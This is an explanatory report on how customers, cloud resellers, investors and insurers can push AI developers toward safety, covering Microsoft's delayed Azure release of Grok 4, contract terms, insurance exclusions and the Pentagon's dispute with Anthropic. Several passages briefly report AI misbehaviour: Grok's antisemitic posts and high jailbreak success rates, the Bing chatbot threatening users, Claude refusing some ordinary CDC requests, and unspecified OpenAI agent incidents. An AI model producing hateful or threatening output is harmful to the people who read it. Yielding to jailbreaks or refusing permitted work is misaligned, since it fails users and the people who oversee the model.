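# Business customers, cloud partners and investors as levers on AI developers' safety

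## How other companies can influence an AI developer

In the summer of 2025, Microsoft ran safety tests on Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, and then held it back from most customers of its Azure cloud. One source called the early results "very ugly" (Warren, *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, 2025). Microsoft gave a handful of customers access first and put the model on general sale only at the end of September, after what Tom's Hardware described as a period of testing (*Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*).

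An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, that trains and sells AI models. It needs revenue, computing power and capital. The companies that supply these have some leverage over it, meaning they can change its conduct by offering or withholding them. Business customers buy access to a developer's models for their own work or products. Cloud partners rent computing power to the developer, resell its models, or both, and often own part of it. Investors provide money in return for a stake.

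One company can belong to several of these groups. Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and has also held nonvoting preferred stock in it. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, that stock accounted for most of a $12.3 billion increase that Amazon reported in a single quarter. Customers can also buy Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch*. Amazon therefore has mixed motives, because it gains as a part-owner when Anthropic grows quickly but has to answer to its own customers as a reseller if a model behaves badly. Because its stock carries no vote, Amazon can put pressure on Anthropic mainly through its contracts.

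Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, surveyed who can change the way corporations govern their AI work so that it better serves the public interest, and how. They believed theirs was the first survey of the subject. They identified nine types of actor: managers, workers and investors inside the corporation, and corporate partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofit organisations, the public, the media and governments outside it. They saw a use for the new institutions that others had proposed to bring such groups together, but argued that each group already has opportunities to act without them. One of their main cases is Google's withdrawal in 2018 from Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video. Management pulled out after journalists reported a leak and more than 3,000 employees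 signed a letter of protest.

In this scheme, "corporate partners" are companies that have a contract with the AI company, including business customers, cloud partners, suppliers and insurers. Partners can influence the AI company through the terms of that contract and by affecting its reputation. The consulting firm Article One Advisors helped Microsoft develop its human rights policies and then publicised the work, which gave Microsoft a reason to keep its promises. Randstad, a staffing contractor, hurt Google's reputation when it allegedly collected face scans of homeless Black people to improve a phone's facial recognition. A partner's own managers, workers and investors can also push it to act, as FedEx's investors did over the name of an American football team.

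A partner's influence over an AI company depends on their relative market power. In their survey, Cihon, Schuett and Baum describe how Microsoft refused to let a Californian police agency put its facial recognition on body cameras, and how Google restricted its celebrity recognition service to a narrow set of customers. In both cases the AI company imposed conditions on its customers, and the survey has no comparable case of a customer imposing conditions on an AI company.

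The balance has shifted since 2021, though not always in the partners' favour. The survey focused on Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft as the leading AI companies, and three of those four now supply computing power to Anthropic. But Anthropic has spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, as Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* points out, so it depends less on any one of them. Similarly, Anthropic relies heavily on its business customers as a group, but losing one would barely affect its revenue. PitchBook (2026) put business customers at 80% of that revenue in June 2026, with more than 1,000 of them paying over $1 million a year.

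Cihon, Schuett and Baum surveyed opportunities to influence AI developers, but did not measure how well these work or assess whether they were feasible or desirable in a given political setting. They left the evaluation of each opportunity to later research. They described their cases as partly a convenience sample, weighted towards large corporations in the United States and Europe.

### What outsiders can see

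Cihon, Schuett and Baum argue that an effort to improve AI governance changes actual AI systems only if it affects at least one phase of their life cycle. They borrow four phases from an expert group of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In research and design, a team chooses the task, the type of model, the performance measures and the data. In testing, it checks how the system performs and compares its behaviour with earlier versions. Deployment involves launch tests, legal compliance, compatibility with older software and deciding who is responsible for the system. In operation and monitoring, the company watches the system's outputs and effects, and either sends problems back to an earlier phase or withdraws the system.

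Outsiders see very different amounts of each phase, and Grok is a convenient example because the facts are public for all four.

xAI trained its Grok models on its own supercomputer, Colossus, as Microsoft noted when it put Grok 4 on sale. So no outside cloud company hosted the research and design phase. A developer that trains on rented machines lets its supplier see at least how much computing it uses, though not necessarily what it is building. Business customers normally see nothing until there is a model to buy.

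xAI released Grok 4 without any safety report (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025), so customers and the public could not check what the company had tested. Microsoft tested the model itself, which few customers have the staff to do.

When Grok 4 went into production on Azure, Microsoft turned on its own content filter by default. Businesses that buy Grok through Azure know about the filter, but a member of the public who uses Grok inside another company's product usually can't tell which safeguards apply.

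Once a model is in operation, outsiders can see some of what it does. In July 2025, anyone on the social network X could read Grok's antisemitic posts, but they could not see the cause. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI said that a code update had made the model rely too heavily on extremist views from users. Business customers can monitor the outputs of their own deployments, as Microsoft told buyers of Grok 4 to do, but they cannot see what happens in anyone else's.

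Outsiders see the least when a developer is deciding what to build and how, which makes it harder for them to prevent harm. They see the most at the end, when a harmful output may already have reached people.

### Four conditions for leverage

An outside company is likely to make a developer safer under four conditions, which follow from the survey's argument and from later cases. No single source lists them in this form.

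1. The outsider must want safety for its own reasons. A company that loses money, customers or reputation when a model causes harm has such a reason. One that profits from the model and bears none of the harm does not.
2. It must be able to observe safety, through its own tests, an independent assessment or reliable disclosure. Otherwise it can reward only the appearance of safety.
3. It must be able to do without the developer. A threat to leave counts for little if the outsider has built its products on one model and has no substitute, or if the developer can replace the outsider within days.
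4. It must hold a right that it can enforce, such as a right to inspect, to suspend a service, to withhold money or to vote. Without one, it can ask for changes but cannot insist on them.

Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing to meet another. A customer with strong inspection rights may be afraid to act on what it finds if it has no alternative supplier. A large shareholder without votes can be well informed and still fail to change the developer's decisions.

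Economic theory gives most reason to doubt the first condition, even though it looks like the easiest to meet because hardly any company wants to be involved in a disaster. The doubt comes from externalities, which are harms that fall on people outside a transaction and that its price does not reflect. Cihon, Schuett and Baum give the example of competition to build more powerful models. These models can improve healthcare and transport, but the energy the competition consumes adds to global warming, and neither the seller nor the buyer pays for that harm.

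A bank that buys an AI model has good reason to care whether the model leaks its clients' data or gives them false answers. It has much less reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to plan an attack on somebody else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes roughly the same distinction: market forces add to legal liability as a reason for care when a product injures its buyers, but they provide too little discipline when accidents, especially catastrophic ones, harm third parties.

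Liability law is supposed to make companies pay for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $50 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The precaution would prevent $100 million in expected harm to society, twice its cost. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution would save its owners only $10 million in expected losses, which gives them a financial reason to refuse it. Investors have the same incentive because they can lose only their stake. A cloud partner that also owns shares may have more to lose, but still far less than $1 trillion.

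Competition makes matters worse because each developer would like the others to do the safety work. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that a developer pays the full cost of its safety research while rivals share the benefit. Trout also notes that one developer's accident could turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident helped to do to nuclear power.

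### Insurers as a test case

Insurers ought to be the exception, because their business is taking on other people's losses. Trout gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. Its owner gains nothing from protecting them and so spends too little on fire resistance. An insurer that covers the whole street does gain when a fire doesn't spread. It can encourage safety by making safety standards a condition of cover, charging careful clients less, inspecting clients, and refusing to pay when they break the terms.

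A company that applies for cyber insurance now has to answer a long questionnaire about its safeguards, and good answers lower the premium, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Cihon, Schuett and Baum expected that insurers could do the same for AI, but cautioned that some AI risks are too new to price or too extreme to cover.

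That caveat has turned out to apply to much of the market. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, reports that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, rated generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability in October 2025. It judged that AI violated three of them and fully met only one. A central problem is the size of the largest possible loss. Insurance pools risks that rarely strike together, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also cannot verify how their clients use AI, and they have no typical claim from which to calculate a premium. Allen lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

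Many insurers have responded by seeking permission to exclude AI from their policies. In 2025 W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. The proposed wording covered any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a claimant's mere allegation might be enough to void the cover. AIG and Great American also asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI, according to S&P Global. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition, which includes any machine-learning system that can create content. One exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies.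 A second removes only personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to injury and damage under product liability cover.

Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and finds that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. He concludes that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI deployment in the United States, and that it regulates mostly by withdrawing coverage. The claim that it is the most important regulator goes further than the evidence, because a filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI but does not show that the insurer has used it. Insurance Journal reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that one of the people who wrote Verisk's exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming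 AI is covered* that most policies still did not mention AI in September.

A few insurers have moved the other way. Before offering cover, Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a client governs its AI. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. This is much closer to what the 2021 survey described, but Allen puts the upper limits of such products at $25 million to $50 million per client.

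Those sums are tiny for the developers themselves. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance cover of at most about $300 million, far less than it might have to pay out. A year later, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

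Insurers therefore do well on two of the four conditions. They don't depend on any one client, and their contracts give them enforceable rights. They do badly on observation. Their motive lasts only while they carry the risk, so an insurer that excludes AI losses has no financial reason to prevent them.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that reward safety. Trout replies that a lack of past data need not prevent this. In the 1970s, insurers of nuclear plants estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while the latest government estimate at the time was one per 20,000 reactor-years. Trout works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, although the research predates the job. Trout also concedes that insurers will not take on catastrophic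 AI risk by default, and proposes that the leading developers form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, with cover made compulsory if they refuse.

Until something of that kind exists, business customers bear much of the uninsured risk. Allen observes that developers cap their liability in their contracts, which leaves the rest to the companies that deploy the models, and that these companies pass some of it on to consumers.

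## What business customers can require in contracts

A company that will suffer from a model's failures has the most influence over the developer before signing a contract. In procurement, large organisations set requirements, compare suppliers and agree terms, and they learn something different about safety at each step.

### The steps of a purchase

A purchase usually starts with a questionnaire. The buyer can ask what tests the developer ran before release, which requests the model refuses, who can read the buyer's data and what went wrong in the past year. The developer answers in writing and may attach a published safety report. The answers are easy to give and hard to check, although a false one may help the buyer if the dispute later goes to court.

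The buyer can also ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023. The standard requires an organisation to have policies, make particular people responsible, assess risks and correct what goes wrong, and an outside auditor checks whether it does. Microsoft asks some of its AI suppliers for this certificate through its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme, in which suppliers confirm each year that they meet Microsoft's data protection rules. The certificate is evidence of how a developer manages AI, and a certified developer can still release a model that misbehaves.

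Testing the model gives better evidence, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is an example of a buyer that checks extensively. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Before the department uses any new Claude model, it and outside cloud companies run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its responses with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations. Most businesses lack the bargaining power to do the same.

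Whatever the buyer wants to rely on afterwards has to go into the contract. Five terms matter most for safety:

- An audit right lets the customer, or someone it appoints, inspect the supplier.
- Incident notice obliges the supplier to report failures within a set time. Much depends on the definition of an incident, because a clause about data breaches won't cover a model that deceives its users.
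- Change notice obliges the supplier to warn customers before it replaces a model or alters a safeguard. Without it, a model that passed the buyer's tests in March may behave differently in April.
- A right to remedy sets a deadline for fixing faults and a penalty for missing it, such as a refund.
- Exit terms let the customer end the contract, recover its data and keep the service running while it moves elsewhere.

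Banks in the European Union have to obtain most of these terms by law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs contracts between financial firms and their technology suppliers. Every contract must cover data protection, service levels, help during an incident and the right to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank, its appointee and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. It must require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service, and provide for a transition period when the contract ends. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The bank must also be able to terminate if it finds weaknesses in how the supplier manages technology risks.

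The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives a small bank contract terms that it would struggle to negotiate alone, because any developer that wants to sell to EU banks has to accept them. But DORA is meant to keep financial firms running, so it doesn't require a bank to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Once the service is running, the buyer can log outputs, measure errors, report faults and ask the supplier for fresh evidence. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. He complained that software companies were putting new features ahead of security, and asked for continuous proof that their controls worked instead of a yearly compliance check. He also warned that reliance on a few suppliers could spread one company's failure through the financial system. The letter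 was about software in general, and suppliers had no contractual duty to follow it.

Renewal gives the buyer a second chance to negotiate, provided that it has tested a substitute well before the contract runs out.

### Whom the terms protect

Most of the contract terms that business customers obtain protect the customers themselves. In the business terms they published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to train their models on customers' data by default, and generally limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A bank that pays $20 million a year could therefore recover at most about $20 million in most cases, even if it lost more.

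The standard terms also protect outsiders, mainly by restricting the customer. Usage policies forbid customers to use a model for purposes such as fraud or building weapons, but the developer makes no matching promise about how it will test its next model for dangerous abilities. A large buyer could ask for one. The contract could, for example, require the developer to keep its published safety policy in force, warn customers before weakening it, and share the findings of outside evaluators. However, the buyer would have to use some of the bargaining power that could otherwise get it a lower price.

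Contracts for a finished product also rarely cover the developer's training or internal testing. Several of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 began during those stages, before any customer had bought the system. A right to audit "the service" would not have covered them. A customer concerned about those stages needs a clause about the developer's internal conduct, but developers have strong reasons to refuse one, including the need to protect trade secrets and unreleased models.

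### How much bargaining power a buyer has

Suppose a bank spends $20 million a year with an AI developer, which is 0.04% of the developer's $50 billion annual revenue. If the developer keeps half of the $20 million as profit and thinks refusing a safety clause carries a one-in-ten chance of losing the bank, refusing costs it an average of $1 million a year in profit. The developer would probably agree to give more notice of changes, which costs little, but not to run an expensive new set of tests before each release.

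A hundred such banks supply $2 billion, or 4% of revenue. On the same assumptions, refusing all of them costs the developer $100 million a year, which would pay for a serious testing programme. The developer needs to build most safeguards only once, so meeting the demands of a hundred banks does not cost a hundred times as much as meeting those of one. This works only if the banks ask for the same thing, because a hundred different tests would cost far more and might achieve less.

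The banks also need another supplier they could switch to. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the business market for access to language models. If all three refuse a clause, a buyer can give up the clause, use a weaker model or do without a model. Switching is also expensive, because the buyer has to rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its tests and obtain new internal approvals. In a Menlo survey earlier that year, only 11% of respondents had switched supplier in the previous 12 months, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier.

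Competition law limits how far rival buyers can combine. If a hundred banks agreed to boycott a developer until it changed its terms, they could face a claim of forming a buyers' cartel, even if their aim was safety. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat joint purchasing as unlikely to cause concern when the buyers' combined share is no more than 15%, both in the market where they buy and in the one where they sell. A hundred large banks might be under that limit as buyers of AI but over it as sellers of banking services. They would be safer developing a common questionnaire or standard and letting each bank decide alone what to do with the answers. European banking supervisors also let banks share one audit of a common supplier. When a law such as DORA sets the terms, the banks don't need an agreement among themselves.

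### What buyers have done

Some older evidence suggests that customers can make companies take AI ethics more seriously. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies between July and September 2023. Thirteen mentioned customers as a reason for their company to act, and all 16 mentioned fear of bad publicity. Customers seemed to matter most in healthcare and finance, where trust is valuable. One interviewee said that companies competing for customers on responsibility could get away with doing little because "no one agrees on what's enough".

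These interviews are only loosely relevant to AI developers' safety. Wang and colleagues grouped consumers and business clients together, and focused mostly on fairness, ethics and bias. The companies included a hiring firm, banks and manufacturers, and few of their problems resembled those of a company training the most capable models.

More recent surveys suggest that buyers are becoming cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported two VentureBeat surveys about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or would within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The August figure is based on about 118 people, because 16% of the 140 respondents worked at organisations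 without such agents. Both surveys are weak evidence about businesses in general because they drew on separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The August survey also had a larger share of respondents with the final say on purchases, but the figure fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%.

Buyers had reason for caution, since 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment reported that a system had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. That may improve their testing, but it also means more buyers rely on a developer's tools to judge AI products, possibly including that developer's own products.

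The VentureBeat respondents changed their own use of AI, with more of them planning to keep a human in charge of approvals. The results don't indicate that any developer altered a model or its internal tests in response. Customers do sometimes get a developer to change its product. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make Claude usable for the agency's work. Anthropic also built separate models for national security customers, called Claude Gov, under a usage policy with fewer restrictions. In both cases the developer loosened its restrictions, though the customers may have had good reasons.

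### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon went much further, trying to make Anthropic give up its remaining restrictions. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but the company had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. These two limits were purely contractual, and according to the district court's order, Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

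In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered in January 2026 that every contract for AI services include such a term. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

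The Pentagon's main argument was that the military, within the law, should decide how to use its tools. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. In a later memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. By his account, Anthropic had said in December that the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, which would be hard to accept in combat. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made a related argument that a company may decline the government's business, but the military cannot plan around a supplier that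 keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the supply chain risk label as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Letters dated 3 March made the designation formal under two laws. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

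The letters were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Mayer Brown, a law firm, advised contractors that the letters applied to defence work but not to other dealings with Anthropic. Even so, contractors had to find out where they used Claude. Under one of the two laws, a contractor that found a banned product in its government work had three business days to report it and ten to submit a plan for dealing with it.

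Many companies reacted more broadly than the letters required. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars of its total revenue for 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. Unlike a private customer, which can withdraw only its own spending, the government could frighten other customers into withdrawing theirs.

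Because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond the first law. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after the date on the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government argued that it would have reached the same view of the risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without criticising it publicly. Lin did not accept this, but stressed that the Pentagon was free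 to choose another supplier. MeriTalk reported that her ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the challenge under the second law, ruled the opposite way on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. In its reading, the second law does not require a hostile motive, so the Pentagon could act on what Anthropic did, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court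 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

This second ruling matters to any supplier that sets limits on military use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the law could now be used to coerce suppliers over openly stated contract terms. CCIA is a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised much the same concern in her dissent.

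On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials from both political parties supported the request. The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it up.

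Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June, with OpenAI and Google among the replacements. Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the last classified work was about to follow. The department changed suppliers but did not get Anthropic to drop the two limits. Leaving took months because the department had relied on a single developer for classified work. Michael said in May that it would "never again" do so, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.

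## What cloud partners can require of the developers they host and fund

Few business customers can test a model as thoroughly as the Pentagon does, but the cloud companies that sell the model can. A cloud company may also rent the developer the computers used to train its models, or own part of the developer. These roles determine what the cloud company can see and what it can refuse.

| Position | What it can see | What it can refuse | Phase it reaches |
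|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The finished model, through its own tests | To sell the model, or to sell it without added safeguards | Deployment, and operation for its own customers |
| Part-owner | Whatever its contract allows, sometimes including unreleased models | More money, or consent where the contract requires it | Potentially all four |
| Supplier of computing power | How many chips the developer uses, and for how long | More capacity, or continued service if the contract allows | Research and design, and operation if the model also runs on its machines |

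Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each a business customer, cloud partner and investor of Anthropic. Anthropic has told investors that the three companies are also its competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

### Reselling a model: Microsoft and Grok

Microsoft had no known stake in xAI and plenty of other models to sell, so it had little to lose by holding Grok 4 back. Earlier in 2025, by contrast, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed engineers to get DeepSeek's R1 and then Grok 3 onto Azure quickly, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, days after the chatbot's antisemitic posts on X. The model did poorly in Microsoft's tests that month, and Microsoft planned a limited preview for August. It began general sale, with the content filter on,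 only at the end of September, almost twelve weeks after xAI's own release, whereas it offers most new OpenAI models on the day they come out.

There is little evidence that the delay changed the model. At the launch Microsoft wrote that it had worked with xAI for a month "to enhance responsible design", and promised to keep hardening the model. But Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), still reported that the model was "less aligned" than the others Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly. It was more likely to produce harmful content and scored worse against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft did not publish its July results, so Grok 4 may have improved since then and still done worse than the other models.

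In February, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced that Grok 4 was "generally available", Microsoft's label for a product ready for production use. The same post introduced Grok 4.1 Fast with another warning about harmful content, but this time Microsoft added a safety prompt, a standing instruction to the model that customers cannot switch off. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the next version, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026), repeats the findings about Grok 4.1, so it is unclear whether Microsoft tested 4.2 separately.

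The warning for Grok 4.3 is the bluntest. Microsoft's *grok-4.3* reports that the company's tests found the model "less safe" than others it had evaluated and sells directly, with significantly higher jailbreak success rates. Microsoft had told Grok 4 customers that they "should" use safety instructions and its content filter. For Grok 4.3, it requires both and warns that they "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

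The pressure led to a delay, stronger safeguards on Azure and a franker warning about the model. The new requirements apply to Azure's customers, not to xAI, and people who use Grok on X get none of Azure's safeguards. Microsoft's entry for a later version, *grok-4.6*, has neither such a warning nor any test results, so the model may be safer or Microsoft may have published less.

A reseller can do more to reduce a model's risks when it has the right to alter the model. DeepSeek lets anyone download and modify R1, and in April 2025 Microsoft released a version it had retrained partly to make it safer. xAI has not made Grok 4 available for download and modification, so Microsoft would need xAI's agreement to retrain it.

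A developer also loses less when one cloud provider refuses to sell its model if others will sell it. There is no well-documented case of Amazon, Google or Oracle holding back another company's model because of safety tests the cloud provider ran itself.

Microsoft had a commercial reason to give way eventually, because it wants Azure to offer businesses every leading model. It also had a reason to be careful. In February 2023, users of its new Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, published conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or declared its love. The product carried Microsoft's name, so Microsoft had to answer for it, and within two weeks of launch it limited each conversation to five questions. Fear of blame works best against failures like these, which are public and easy to trace to the seller.

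### Owning part of a developer

A part-owner can learn about a model much earlier than a reseller can. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), but they redacted many details and often did not name the partnership they were describing.

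The cloud companies had obtained several kinds of rights:

- **Consultation and control.** At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Amazon and Google reportedly held shares without votes.
- **Exclusivity.** At least one developer could not, in effect, release a model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.
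- **Information.** Cloud companies could see model specifications, development methods and the processes for testing models. In at least one partnership, the two companies' engineers worked inside each other's teams.
- **Money.** Cloud companies received a share of revenue, and developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. Anthropic's early commitments came to at least $4 billion for Amazon and $3 billion for Google.

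Several of these rights could carry a safety condition. A cloud company that gets advance notice of a release could ask for more tests first. One with access to unreleased models could run the tests itself. The exclusivity term might let a cloud company delay a release everywhere by refusing to launch the model on its own cloud, although the FTC's staff describe the term as a way to stop developers from luring customers elsewhere with newer or better models. Investment paid in instalments could depend on an independent safety assessment. But the staff do not report that any of these rights depended on safety.

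The public terms of the current deals contain little more. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that it owned about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The announcement's only mention of safety is in a term that lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain these guardrails. The phrase appears to limit what Microsoft may do with OpenAI's technology, and gives Microsoft no obvious power over how OpenAI develops it.

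Microsoft (2026) announced a looser agreement with OpenAI in April. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, though they normally launch on Azure first. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reported that, before the change, Microsoft had considered suing OpenAI and Amazon over a $50 billion cloud deal that might have infringed its exclusivity, which is a commercial right. There is no public sign that Microsoft has threatened OpenAI over a safety right.

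Cloud partners can make their funding depend on what a developer achieves, and Anthropic's have tied theirs to growth. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more. The contracts that Anthropic published before its stock market listing let Google make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and they tie Amazon's funding to computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic blacked out the exact targets and large parts of the commercial agreements, so the public cannot rule out a safety condition.

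Cloud partners' ownership stakes in developers weaken their motive for caution. Before the listing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%. If an early release added $10 billion to Anthropic's value, Amazon's share of the gain would be about $1.5 billion. If the release also carried a 1% chance of a disaster, the disaster would have to cost Amazon about $150 billion before delaying the release made financial sense for Amazon.

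Amazon also earns money from selling Claude. It reportedly charges Anthropic for the computing and then takes half of the remaining gross profit, according to 張 (2026), in *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀*. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

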